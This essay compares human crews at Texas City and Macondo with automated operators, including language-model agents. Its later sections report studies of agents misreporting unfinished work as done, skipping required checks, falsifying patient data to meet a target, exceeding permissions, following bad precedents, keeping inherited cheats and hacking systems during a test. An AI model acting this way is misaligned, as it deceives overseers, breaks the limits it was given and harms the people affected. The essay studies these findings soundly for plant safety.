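### Work as imagined at Macondo

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board explains Macondo by the gap between work as imagined and work as done. BP planned the temporary abandonment and Transocean's crew carried it out. Transocean had policies on how to develop procedures, but its crew lacked written procedures and work instructions for the job. The two companies also made several changes that could have weakened the well's barriers, without first assessing the hazards. The Board found similar conflicts between planned and actual work in the report on a well control incident on another rig, the M.G.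 Hulme, Jr.

At Texas City, crews had drifted from an instruction that told them what liquid level to aim for. At Macondo, the plan never defined a passing result for the negative pressure test. That gap was there from the start, so it was not drift, and telling the men to follow the procedure would not have helped.

A written definition of a successful pressure test might well have prevented the Deepwater Horizon blowout, but the men would still have had to follow it while a respected colleague told them the reading was harmless.

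The Board's argument also helps explain Texas City, where the procedure seems to have been written for a steadier startup than the one operators faced. It does less to explain why the men at Macondo accepted the bladder effect, since doing so was partly a mistake of judgement.

### Is drift only visible in hindsight?

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those he told the outcome judged it more likely than those he didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Accident investigators face the same problem. They start with an explosion and work backwards through years of records, and Rasmussen's argument implies that they will always find a broken rule there.

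The Baker Panel's findings strengthen this objection. The panel criticised all five refineries it examined for the same tolerance, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. If these habits usually don't lead to disaster, it may be unfair to call them steps toward one.

The best reply to the charge of hindsight is to look only at evidence from before the accident. The refinery's computer recorded the overfilling as it happened, so hindsight could not have changed the figures. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, auditors reported in 2001 that some of the refinery's procedures were out of date and did not match what crews did, and recommended checking the procedures in every unit. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 called for a second board operator during startups, and a supervisor raised the shortage of board operators again in November 2004. Henry Kister, a specialist in distillation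 towers, had advised in 1990 against going ahead with a startup without a reliable level reading. One of the key risks identified for 2005 was that "Texas City kills someone".

Few of these warnings pointed to the raffinate splitter. Neither the 2001 audit nor another in 2004 made a finding about its unit in particular, and a general fear that somebody would die could have applied to many parts of the refinery. But a claim of drift requires evidence that people were using up a safety margin without knowing how much was left, not that anyone predicted the explosion, and the startup records show this. The Baker Panel's finding that Whiting, another of the five refineries, overfilled a tower within the year also gives this argument some support.

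The same reply does not work for the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. The main evidence that crews had become used to such readings is Anderson's remark about the bladder effect, and the men who reported the remark already knew the well had blown out.

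## How do automated operators treat written procedures, targets and local precedent?

The crews at Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon had written instructions, a job to finish and the example of colleagues to follow. An automated operator may be in the same position. How much each of these influences affects it depends on how it chooses its next action.

### Three kinds of automated operator

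A fixed-rule operator compares measurements with numbers that an engineer has programmed, and acts on the result. The simplest example is a control loop. If the board operator at Texas City had set the tower's outlet valve to automatic, a controller would have repeatedly compared the level with the 50 percent target and opened or closed the valve according to the difference. A longer program carries out many such actions in sequence, starting each one only when a measurement meets the condition for it. It might add feed until the level reaches 50 percent, then start a pump, and then light a burner.

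A control program runs code that an engineer wrote from the written procedure, and it never consults the procedure itself. If the equipment changes, someone has to change the code too. Refineries and chemical plants have relied on control loops for decades, but people do most of the work by hand when a unit is starting up, shutting down or running abnormally. On drilling rigs, programmed sequences handle repetitive jobs such as adding lengths of pipe.

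A data-trained operator is a mathematical function that turns current readings into a valve position or a heating rate, without following a list of steps. Developers can train it by imitation, adjusting the function until it matches what human operators did when the readings were similar. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the results of each action, for example with points for good product and a penalty for wasted heat, and adjust the function to raise the total. The written procedure affects the operator only as far as it shaped the records or the score.

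The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced in March 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. A year later Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted it for regular use. The controller's job is close to that of the raffinate splitter's operators, though keeping a column steady is easier than starting one up.

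The third kind, a language-model agent, relies on a model, which is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The agent software gives the model a text containing its instructions, the procedure and a list of tools, such as a command that reads a gauge or one that moves a valve. The model writes a continuation, which may include a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model writes a final report.

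The procedure is only one part of the text the model works from, which may also include a production target, last month's log, a note from the previous shift and a record of everything the agent has done so far. Developers train models to give priority to instructions, but nothing in how the agent runs guarantees that the model will give the procedure more weight than the rest.

Language-model agents are much less established in plant control than the other two kinds. Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* that such agents could make industrial automation more adaptable, but that engineers had no standard way to compare them. The team, from a university in Hamburg and the engineering company Siemens, built a test from Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a program works out how to restack blocks. The test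 runs in simulation and bears little resemblance to running a distillation tower.

An interlock belongs to none of these kinds, because it enforces one limit and doesn't operate the plant. A plant can therefore use the same interlock whether its operator is a human crew, a control program or an agent.

An engineer can usually tell what a fixed-rule operator will do by reading its program. Nobody can yet read a language model this way, so researchers have to test its behaviour, and they have mostly done so on office and software tasks.

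### How often do agents complete a procedure correctly?

Two benchmarks from 2025 with almost the same name tested agents on written procedures. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed SOPBench, set agents 663 tasks in a bank, a vehicle licensing office, a library, a health service and an online market. Each task involved an action that the agent could take only after certain checks. Before booking a driving test, for example, it had to confirm the customer's age, their eligibility and the time slot. A second system with the same rules written in code supplied the correct result. An agent passed only if it broke no rule, left the database in the right state and ran the required checks first, so a correct guess was not enough.

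GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 percent, and five other models between 31 and 44 percent. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, passed 92 percent of the healthcare tasks, but the researchers didn't run it on the others because of the cost. Pass rates fell when a task combined more rules, or when the simulated customer tried to persuade the agent to ignore one.

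*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) used longer documents modelled on industrial ones. The Amazon team wrote more than 1,800 tasks in ten areas, including classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft. A language model drafted the procedures and people checked them. The team then made some procedures harder to follow by adding background, outdated alternatives and unnecessary tools. Two common agent designs completed 27 and 48 percent of the tasks. When agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time.

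All of these models are now old. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites newer results on the Amazon benchmark, where Claude 4 Opus completed 72 percent of tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a later model, completed 63 percent. The best score ranged from 57 to 100 percent, depending on the area.

Schabert and Peters also found that some of the failures came from the documents. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 61 percent of the tasks with the original procedures and 83 percent with rewritten ones that marked the compulsory steps, named the tool for each step, and gave thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. Adding words such as "must" without the other changes made almost no difference. The plan for the negative pressure test at Macondo lacked the kind of detail that the rewrite added.

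But the rewrite also produced more correct answers from agents that had skipped the work. In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four models on 13 kinds of task and recorded which tools each agent used. On a business background check, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. Over all tasks such runs were much rarer, at 2.1 to 4.5 percent of trials. A supervisor who looked only at the answers would have seen nothing wrong, as would one who looked only at the signed checklists at Texas City.

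The researchers then tried giving the agent each step of the procedure only after it had reported on the previous one. The share of trials in which the agent answered correctly without doing the work fell to 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The smallest model became more accurate, but the three stronger ones lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, probably because they could no longer look ahead or correct an earlier step. The measure of compliance was lenient, since an agent counted as following the procedure if it used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When the researchers required every tool, two of the stronger models did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery.

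They left out the warehouse package inspection tasks because a programming error made the barcode checker give wrong results. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully would have reached the wrong answer in 41 percent of cases. The flaw was accidental, but it made these tasks more like the situation at Texas City than most of the tasks the designers intended.

### Do agents report unfinished work as done?

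Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents reported with what they had done. They asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how they had done so. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received at least one line unique to that file.

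Even by this generous standard, agents left files unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, opened every file in 47 of 100 runs. Admitting the gap might have kept an unfinished review useful, but agents did not do so in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs. They explicitly claimed to have read everything in about half of the incomplete runs, and did not mention the gap in more than a quarter.

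Another language model sorted the reports into these categories, so the exact shares depend on how it classified them, but the count of unread files came from the record of tool use. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, reports a similar case from ordinary use, described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand story about one user, though it fits the pattern in the experiment. According to the article, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent sometimes claimed to have finished very difficult or impossible tasks.

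Agents sometimes report success despite having evidence of failure. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a telephone-support task in which an agent measured a connection speed below the required one and then declared the job done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that the rate of false success reports ranged from 13 to 89 percent, depending on the model. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents stopped after a brief look.

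The same study tested automatic ways to detect false reports. On a set of tasks with personal apps, language models acting as judges scored only 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler statistical program that looked at the sequence of the agent's actions scored 0.95. So a plant would do better to examine an agent's command log than to ask another model whether the agent had done its checks.

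### Do agents break rules to meet a target?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in situations where they can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one of the 40 scenarios, the agent's task is to invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial. Its instructions tell it to accept only patients who meet the medical criteria, and only 30 of the 55 on file do. One model decided that the other 25 patients' records probably contained data entry errors and overwrote the test results.

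Each scenario had two versions. In one, the user told the agent to make sure it reached the target, while in the other the user only made clear that reaching it would be good. The environments deliberately included weak controls, such as a program that checked whether a safety log existed but not whether its contents were true. Four language models scored each run, and the researchers took the median score.

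Of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke a rule in a way the judges considered deliberate. GPT-5.5 did so in 21 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 percent and Grok 4.20 in 63 percent. Explicitly demanding that the model meet the target made little difference for some models. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 25 percent of runs (10 of 40) when the user only mentioned the target and in 17.5 percent (7 of 40) when the user demanded it. Across nine models compared with their predecessors, the rate had risen in four families and fallen in five, so newer models were not reliably safer. Some models later rated their own conduct as unethical.

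Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in the 40 scenarios, which shows that a model can follow a rule despite pressure to meet a target. But with so few scenarios, the researchers calculate that its true failure rate on scenarios of this type could be as high as about 9 percent. They also say that their results cannot be used to estimate how often such violations happen in real use.

Deadlines and scarce resources can have a similar effect. In *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) describe pressure as the work still required divided by the resources left, so it grows as time runs out even if nothing else goes wrong. They offer this ratio as a way of thinking about pressure, not a formula for calculating it. In their experiments, they gave agents strict rules that blocked the task, such as a ban on air travel for an urgent trip. The right response was to refuse and explain why.

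Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 55 percent of the rules, down from 71 percent, while its task success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. When the researchers had it review its own plan for violations first, it produced slightly more elaborate justifications for breaking the rules. GPT-4o is an old model, and an operator rarely faces a task that is impossible by design. Still, the result resembles the effect of workplace pressure that Rasmussen described.

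Some agents cross limits even without a deadline or target, because the extra step is useful. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks that each offered both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent that had everything it needed to write an email also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable models exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 percent of runs, although for 86 percent of the tasks at least one run succeeded without doing so. Models that stayed within bounds more often also tended to finish fewer tasks.

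Cao and colleagues use "drift" for an agent that exceeds its authority within a single task, not for a change over years. Their drift rates are probably higher than ordinary work would produce, because they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took the shortcut. People who checked a sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent of them.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) comes closest to the situation of an operator whose procedure conflicts with an instruction to finish. It tested 12 models that anyone can download in simulated offices. The rules were in internal documents, and the agent could not fulfill the user's request without overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. The software prompted the agent to complete the task, and prompted it again whenever it stopped early.

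The agents broke rules from workplace documents more often than they broke the same rules stated by the user. Almost all the violations came after a tool had shown the agent the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents' final reports often omitted the violation. If this carries over to a plant, a startup procedure in a document store would influence an agent less than a supervisor's message asking it to get the unit running, even if the agent had read both.

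### Does precedent change what agents do?

A crew learns what is normal from earlier startups, older colleagues and the last shift, while an AI agent takes its precedents from whatever text is in its context. Researchers have tested several kinds of precedent.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied what happens after an exception that was entirely correct. They gave an agent a queue of ten requests, such as deleting old files, and the seventh concerned an item that it must not touch, such as a file under a legal hold. In one version of the queue, the third item was an ordinary file. In the other, it was a file that had also been under a legal hold, but a lawyer had lifted it, so the agent was right to delete it. Everything else was identical. The effect of the precedent is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

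effect = P(violation after a lifted hold) − P(violation after an ordinary file)

An agent that judged each item by its own status would score zero. All 13 models scored above zero, but their scores varied greatly. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Violations after an ordinary item | Violations after a correct exception |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
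| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of what the agent had done. When they changed its earlier deletion to a refusal, the agent became more likely to refuse the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. So the agents seemed to copy their own decision from a similar case instead of checking the new one. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 percent of the effect.

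When asked for a one-word verdict before acting, most of the models wrote that the forbidden item was allowed. One agent deleted a file that was still on legal hold, then reported that it had found no legal holds in force. An inspector searching the log would have found no wrong step before the violation, because the earlier exception was correct.

All 13 models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the table shows each one at the settings that produced the largest effect. For Seed-OSS-36B the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Extra training on pairs of lifted and active restrictions brought every model that received it to nearly 100 percent compliance, so training can correct the weakness. But the experiment shows that a model can become less likely to follow a rule after one legitimate exception, without the repetition that crews needed at Texas City.

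Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested larger models on precedents that were plainly bad. Each of his 100 scenarios listed three harmful decisions that had already been made and offered four next steps, two of them safe. With a neutral instruction, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful step. When he added one sentence telling them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose a harmful step in 91 to 98 percent of cases. With the same sentence but a history of safe decisions, no model did so in more than 8 percent.

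A bad history therefore changed these four models only when it came with an instruction to follow it. Some other models needed no such instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful step in 76 percent of cases with the neutral wording, although this fell to 47 percent when he changed the order of the options. He switched off step-by-step reasoning where he could, which may have made the models easier to influence. An instruction to do things the way the unit has always done them would be unremarkable at a refinery, and a manager who gave it might not know that the records contained years of high startups.

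*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller in which models stopped following an instruction after seeing repeated examples that contradicted it, and followed the pattern in the examples instead. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of whether this would happen.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory of harmless tasks they had completed. The models then carried out more harmful requests than before. On a set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 percent. When the researchers later replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to where they had started. This suggests that the content of the memories, and not just the longer text,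 raised the rates.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories covered only how to get things done, not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. The experiment measured whether agents obeyed harmful requests, not whether they skipped steps in a procedure. Even so, a log of successful startups is one-sided in the same way, because it records what crews did and seldom a decision to wait.

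Agents also inherit work from each other. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes sessions in which a stronger model took over after a weaker one had done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. The stronger model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Leading models passed 81 percent of these takeovers, compared with 97 percent when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures they left the cheat in the final code, in many cases after pointing out that it was wrong.

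There is also some evidence that models defer to colleagues. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models sometimes gave up an answer they got right on their own when a unanimous group of other models gave a wrong one. They did this less often when the group lacked a safety credential. The experiment tested answers to questions, not actions, but the setting resembles the discussion of the bladder effect in the drill shack.

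### What the tests cannot show about a plant

Such behaviour also occurs in real use, but the available reports don't show how common it is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, agents both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. The compilers took 18 cases from their own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly reports by the companies that built the models, and they warn that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine checks could have caught all 44.

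Some later cases did more damage. Nolan reports that developers lost files and a database to an OpenAI model in July 2026, and that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a security test to try to do well on it. These failures were in computer systems, where an owner can often restore a copy.

A plant differs from these tests in ways that could make an agent perform better or worse. In most of the experiments, an action changes a file or a database at once, and the next reading shows the result. The Texas City operator left a valve shut in the morning and saw no effect that worried him for about three hours. An agent in his place would have to connect rising pressure with a step omitted hours earlier, which office tasks rarely require.

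The tools in a benchmark also normally return true information. Agents that ignore a correct rule fail, but few benchmarks test what an agent does when a gauge gives a plausible false reading, as the level transmitter did at Texas City. The faulty barcode checker came closest, but Schabert and Peters removed it because it spoiled the scoring. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent would question an instrument.

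The habits at Texas City built up over at least five years, while researchers can test whether one precedent changes an agent's next decision within a session. An agent that starts each session with no memory could not accumulate habits in that way, though it could still find them in the logs. An agent with a growing memory might accumulate them, but the experiments on this cover hundreds of steps, not years of operation.

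These percentages also aren't directly comparable with a crew's record. Crews kept the raffinate splitter within its level and pressure limits in one of 19 startups, which is worse than almost every score above, but they were running a real tower with a procedure that didn't fit it. A fair comparison would put an agent and a trained crew through the same startup on a plant simulator, with the same outdated procedure and faulty transmitter.

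## Which of these habits would a procedure-following automated operator have resisted?

A procedure-following automated operator can resist a bad habit only if a clear, up-to-date written rule requires something better. The operator must also be able to check with its own instruments whether it is following the rule, and nobody with authority over it can have told it to do something else.

Each of these conditions failed somewhere at Texas City. BP's rule that experienced people should oversee a startup was in a separate safety guideline, not in the startup steps, which required "adequate" staffing without defining it. An operator that followed the outdated leak test exactly would have opened the tower's relief valves. No instrument could show whether the contractors had left the area. Anyone running the startup could write "N/A" beside a step and skip it.

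The table shows which habits each kind of operator would probably have resisted.

| Habit | Fixed-rule operator | Data-trained operator | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the tower past 50 percent | Yes | Not if it learned from past startups | Probably |
| Keeping the outlet valve in manual or shut | Yes, until a person took over the valve | Not if it learned from past startups | Doubtful, once someone had told it to keep the valve shut |
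| Heating too fast or too far | Yes, as far as the furnace allowed | Not if it learned from past startups | Probably |
| Signing for checks that nobody did | Only where an instrument could confirm the check | No, because it doesn't use a checklist | Doubtful |
| Carrying on without an experienced supervisor | No, unless its program required one to sign in | No | Only if it had the guideline and someone told it he had left |
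| Passing the failed pressure test | Yes, with a written limit for every gauge | Unlikely, with so few failed tests to learn from | Probably, with the same written limit |

### The level and the outlet valve

The 50 percent rule is well suited to automation because it sets a numerical level that an instrument can measure and a valve can control. A fixed-rule operator would have stopped filling at 50 percent during the night and put the outlet valve in automatic, which would have prevented the overfilling even with the badly calibrated transmitter.

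An automated operator trained to imitate the crews would have had 18 earlier startups to copy, and in most of them the level went off the scale. If it had been trained by reinforcement learning instead, its behavior would have depended on how its developers scored it. A heavy penalty for tripping the furnace and little or none for a high level would have led it to favor a high level, as the crews did, without copying them.

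A language-model agent would probably have kept to the 50 percent limit if it had the right page of the procedure and nobody was pressing it to finish. In tests, some recent models follow explicit limits reliably, but others break them to meet a target. These tests used office tasks, so the results may not carry over to running a plant.

### What obeying the rule might have cost

The crews at Texas City filled the tower high because they feared losing the liquid level and tripping the furnace. An automated operator that held the level at 50 percent would have run the risk of losing it and tripping the furnace in every startup.

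Figures in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report give a rough estimate of the margin. At 50 percent, the liquid stood 2.5 feet above the bottom of the transmitter's range. When the level falls, a controller in automatic closes the outlet, but it cannot refill the tower faster than the feed comes in. On 23 March the level rose about 54 feet in the 85 minutes after the feed started, or roughly 0.6 feet a minute, partly because of the heat. At that rate the controller would need about four minutes to recover from a 2.5-foot drop. It could have handled a slow swing, but a sudden one might still have starved the pump.

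The risk of the tower level dropping too low was probably smaller than usual that morning. The night crew had already filled the heat exchangers and piping, so the level was less likely to drop when the pumps started. The transmitter also read low, so the tower would have held slightly more liquid than the screen showed. But the backup low-level alarm was broken too, so the operator would have depended on the transmitter and the furnace trip for warning.

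A furnace trip would have protected the tubes but stalled the startup. Someone would have had to relight the burners by hand and begin heating again. Crews started this tower about four times a year, so managers would have run into the problem repeatedly, and before long somebody would have asked for a change.

Engineers could have changed the rule properly by carrying out a management of change review and trying a higher level, such as 70 percent, that was still within the transmitter's range. Or a supervisor could have switched the operator to manual for startups, or raised its target to 99 percent without a review, as crews were allowed to edit the written steps. In either case, the automated operator would have made the conflict between the rule and the furnace obvious at the first startup, whereas the crews had worked around it for at least five years. Whether anyone then dealt with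 it safely would have depended on the managers.

### The heating limits

A fixed-rule operator can also compare a temperature with a limit. On 23 March the liquid returning from the furnace reached 307°F, well above the permitted 275°F, and it passed 290°F in five of the 19 startups. But operators had to light or put out burners by hand to make large changes in the heat, so a program could have slowed the heating only in coarse steps, with help from people outside.

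An operator that kept to the limit of 50°F an hour would have taken longer to heat the liquid. The rate and peak on 23 March imply that the liquid started at about 90°F. Heating it to 275°F would have taken about 3.7 hours at the limit, 2.5 hours at that day's rate of 73°F an hour, and 1.2 hours at 150°F an hour, a rate that crews exceeded in six startups. The operator could have been more than two hours slower than the fastest crews, and it would have looked inefficient to anyone comparing times.

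An automated operator that kept to the heating limit but left the outlet closed would still have overfilled the tower. Slower heating would have delayed the overflow from 1:14 to about two o'clock, but with the feed still running, the tower would have gone on filling at roughly 0.6 feet a minute. The extra time might have helped if somebody had noticed the problem.

### Signatures and supervisors

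A fixed-rule operator waits for a signal that each step is complete, so it can't skip a check to save time. But many of the startup checks produced no signal. When operators at the control board tried to move the faulty vent valve, colleagues had to stand outside to see whether it moved. Unless the valve had a position sensor, the program would have had to show a message and wait for someone to press a button. A supervisor who would initial a form for tests he had stopped could also have pressed the button without the check being done.

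A language-model agent could have asked the technicians for their results, and an accurate record would have shown that they had tested only some of the alarms. The agent would then have had to refuse to continue when a supervisor said there was no time. In tests, agents often report unfinished work as done even without that pressure, so a plant would need to compare the agent's reports with the technicians' own records.

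Automation would have helped least with the missing supervisor. In a 2001 review, BP staff proposed that managers consider rewriting the startup procedures to require a supervisor on each shift. The proposal had a target date of December 2001, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found it still open in 2007. Reviews had also called for a second board operator, but the procedure provided for one only during certain activities, such as when another unit in the group was starting at the same time. An automated operator following the procedure would therefore have started the unit with the staff on hand.

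When Supervisor A left at 10:47, the procedure had no step that would have made an automated operator stop. The other day supervisor had come from BP's neighbouring chemical plant after 25 years there and knew little about the unit. Two experienced technicians knew it but were working at another unit, where they earned more. A program could have required a qualified person to sign in every hour, which would have stopped the startup before noon. But an engineer would have had to put the guideline into the program, and BP had not even put it into the procedure.

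### The order to keep the valve shut

The board operator believed his lead operator had told him not to send heavy raffinate to storage, although the procedure required him to send it there. An automated operator in his place would have had to choose between the procedure and the apparent instruction.

A fixed-rule operator cannot receive telephone calls, so it would have opened the outlet valve and left it open until a person took control, which would have saved the tower. Following the procedure could still have been dangerous if the tank really had been full, because the liquid would have had no room there. On 23 March the tank evidently had some room, since heavy raffinate flowed to storage at up to 27,500 barrels a day once the valve was open.

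If the tank had been full, the safe response would have been to stop the feed, because liquid could not leave the tower. The shift directors had reached much the same conclusion that morning when they decided the startup could not go ahead. A fixed-rule operator would have reached it only if its program checked for space in the tank before starting the feed.

A language-model agent could have received the instruction and might well have obeyed it, since agents in office tests followed a user's rules better than rules in workplace documents. An agent built to obey whoever was in charge would also have had trouble identifying that person. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the day lead operator had been assigned a lead position for the maintenance shutdown, but nobody had clearly made him responsible for leading the startup.

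A better design would have the agent repeat any instruction that conflicted with the procedure and name the valve concerned. The lead operator said he had meant the light raffinate, so a question such as "Shall I keep the heavy raffinate outlet closed?" would probably have exposed the misunderstanding. The Board reviewed research on communication and similarly concluded that messages between people are most reliable when they are both spoken and written, and when the listener can confirm them. A human operator could have asked the same question, but a program can ask it every time, even when everyone is in a hurry.

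An automated operator that always followed the procedure over a person's orders would create a different danger, because it might ignore someone shouting at it to stop. One solution is to let anyone cut the feed or halt the startup, but allow only a named manager to loosen a limit, after a review.

### A written limit and the 1,400 psi reading

The men at Macondo had no written definition of a passing negative pressure test, so they were free to accept a theory that investigators for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called implausible. An automated operator following fixed rules could not have accepted a theory, but it would have needed such a definition, and its result would have depended heavily on the wording.

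Suppose the rule had required every gauge open to the well to stay near zero for 30 minutes after the crew bled off the pressure, with no more than five barrels coming back. An automated operator following that rule would have recorded a failure at 4:58 p.m., when the drill pipe pressure rose again to 1,262 psi. The leaking preventer may have caused part of that rise, but the crew would still have had to fix the leak and repeat the test. The next two attempts would also have failed, the last because the drill pipe was at 1,400 psi, even though the kill line was at zero.

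Suppose an engineer had written the rule from BP's permit, which named only the kill line, and from the well site leaders' criterion for a pass, which was no flow. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, so an operator that followed this rule perfectly would have passed the well, as the crew did.

The rule would also have to limit retries. On 20 April the crew repeated the test in different ways until one line gave the expected result. An automated operator that could keep retrying until it got a pass would eventually get one in the same way if one of its lines was blocked. After a failed test, it would need to find the cause before accepting a later result.

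Even if the automated operator had correctly failed the test, the well site leader could have accepted Anderson's explanation and overruled the result. The operator would have made more difference if it had refused to start replacing the mud with seawater without a pass, or if any failure had required a call to Houston.

A language-model agent given the same written limits would probably have reported that the test failed, since that only required comparing numbers. It would have been less reliable if it also had to judge whether the bladder effect explained the reading. Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a group disagrees with them, and the experienced men in the drill shack accepted that explanation. An operator trained on past data would have had the same problem as Vidrine, because records with hardly any failed tests would not have taught it to recognise one.

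### Can software read a negative pressure test?

Industry definitions of the negative pressure test cover how to set it up but not always how to judge the result. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, takes its definition from a 2013 standard on deepwater wells. It describes lowering the pressure in the well below that of the surrounding rock, but gives no passing result. American rules now require companies to define a passing result in their permit applications, so an automated operator on a similar well should have a criterion to apply.

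A language-model agent could also have consulted Transocean's well control handbook, which gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill* quotes. By the handbook's definition, any inflow from the rock during the test was a kick, but the agent would still have had to confirm that the returning fluid came from the rock.

Inventors have tried to automate the interpretation of the negative pressure test. The patent *Method and system for performing negative pressure tests* (Livesay and Livesay, 2024) describes a program that takes settings from a user and pressure readings from a sensor, filters the readings, chooses one of several models of the test, and runs the data through it. A patent does not have to prove that an invention works well in practice, so this one is evidence of interest in the problem but not of the program's accuracy.

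Such a program could have been useful in the drill shack, where nobody seems to have calculated the expected pressures or volumes, though its predictions would have depended on what the user entered. If the crew had entered only seawater below the preventer, the program would have predicted equal readings on the two gauges, and the mismatch with the real readings would have been a helpful warning. But a user who wanted the test to pass could have added spacer to the model until most of the mismatch disappeared. A good program would then have had to show that even the largest possible amount of spacer could not explain all of the 1,400 psi.

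The rig's movement is another difficulty. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) uses offshore pressure tests as an example of finding a temporary change in noisy data. These tests raise the pressure to look for leaks, so they are the reverse of the test at Macondo. Waves move a floating rig up and down, which makes the pressure readings rise and fall in a nearly regular pattern. The paper suggests treating each reading as the sum of two parts:

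z = s + y

Here z is the measured pressure, s is the effect of the waves, and y is everything else, which varies randomly around an average μ. When a test begins, the average of y changes from μ to μ + A, where A is the size of the pressure change. The program tries to detect when this shift begins and ends.

This method finds when a test took place, which is necessary before checking the pressure for a leak, but it doesn't determine whether the well is sealed. A negative test would also need a somewhat different approach, because pressure returning from a leak may build up gradually instead of jumping to a new level. On 20 April, everyone in the drill shack could see the signal, so software would have helped mainly by comparing the reading with a limit set before the test began.

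### Compared with a plain interlock

The raffinate splitter had no automatic device to stop the feed when the level was too high, although the idea was well established by 2005. A 1985 book on distillation control suggested reducing the feed as the level rose and eventually stopping it. After the Milford Haven explosions in 1994, the British safety regulator recommended an automatic safeguard against overfilling, such as a shutdown of the feed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of automatic high-level controls at Texas City among the root causes and recommended that the refinery fit its distillation towers with several level indicators and "appropriate automatic controls". Its examples of suitable safeguards included cutting off the feed and shutting down the furnace when the level was high, though it did not specify an interlock.

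On the night of 22–23 March, an interlock set to cut the feed at 85 percent would have stopped the filling with a little over 8 feet in the tower. It would have worked even with the badly calibrated transmitter, because liquid had not yet covered the instrument. A trip at 100 percent would never have worked, because the reading peaked just below that when cold raffinate covered the transmitter. But a trip at 85 percent could have missed an overfilling that began when the tower was already hot, because the transmitter read only 78 percent when covered by hot raffinate. A limit in the low seventies would have caught overfilling in either case.

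The choice of instrument matters as well. If engineers had connected the interlock to the second high-level alarm instead, it would have failed with the alarm, whose worn and misaligned parts jammed when investigators tested it. Henry Kister, the distillation specialist, recommended extra instruments that can detect liquid above the normal range, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower. The weight of the liquid would have been hard to miss. In pounds per square inch, it adds:

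pressure = 0.433 × specific gravity × height in feet

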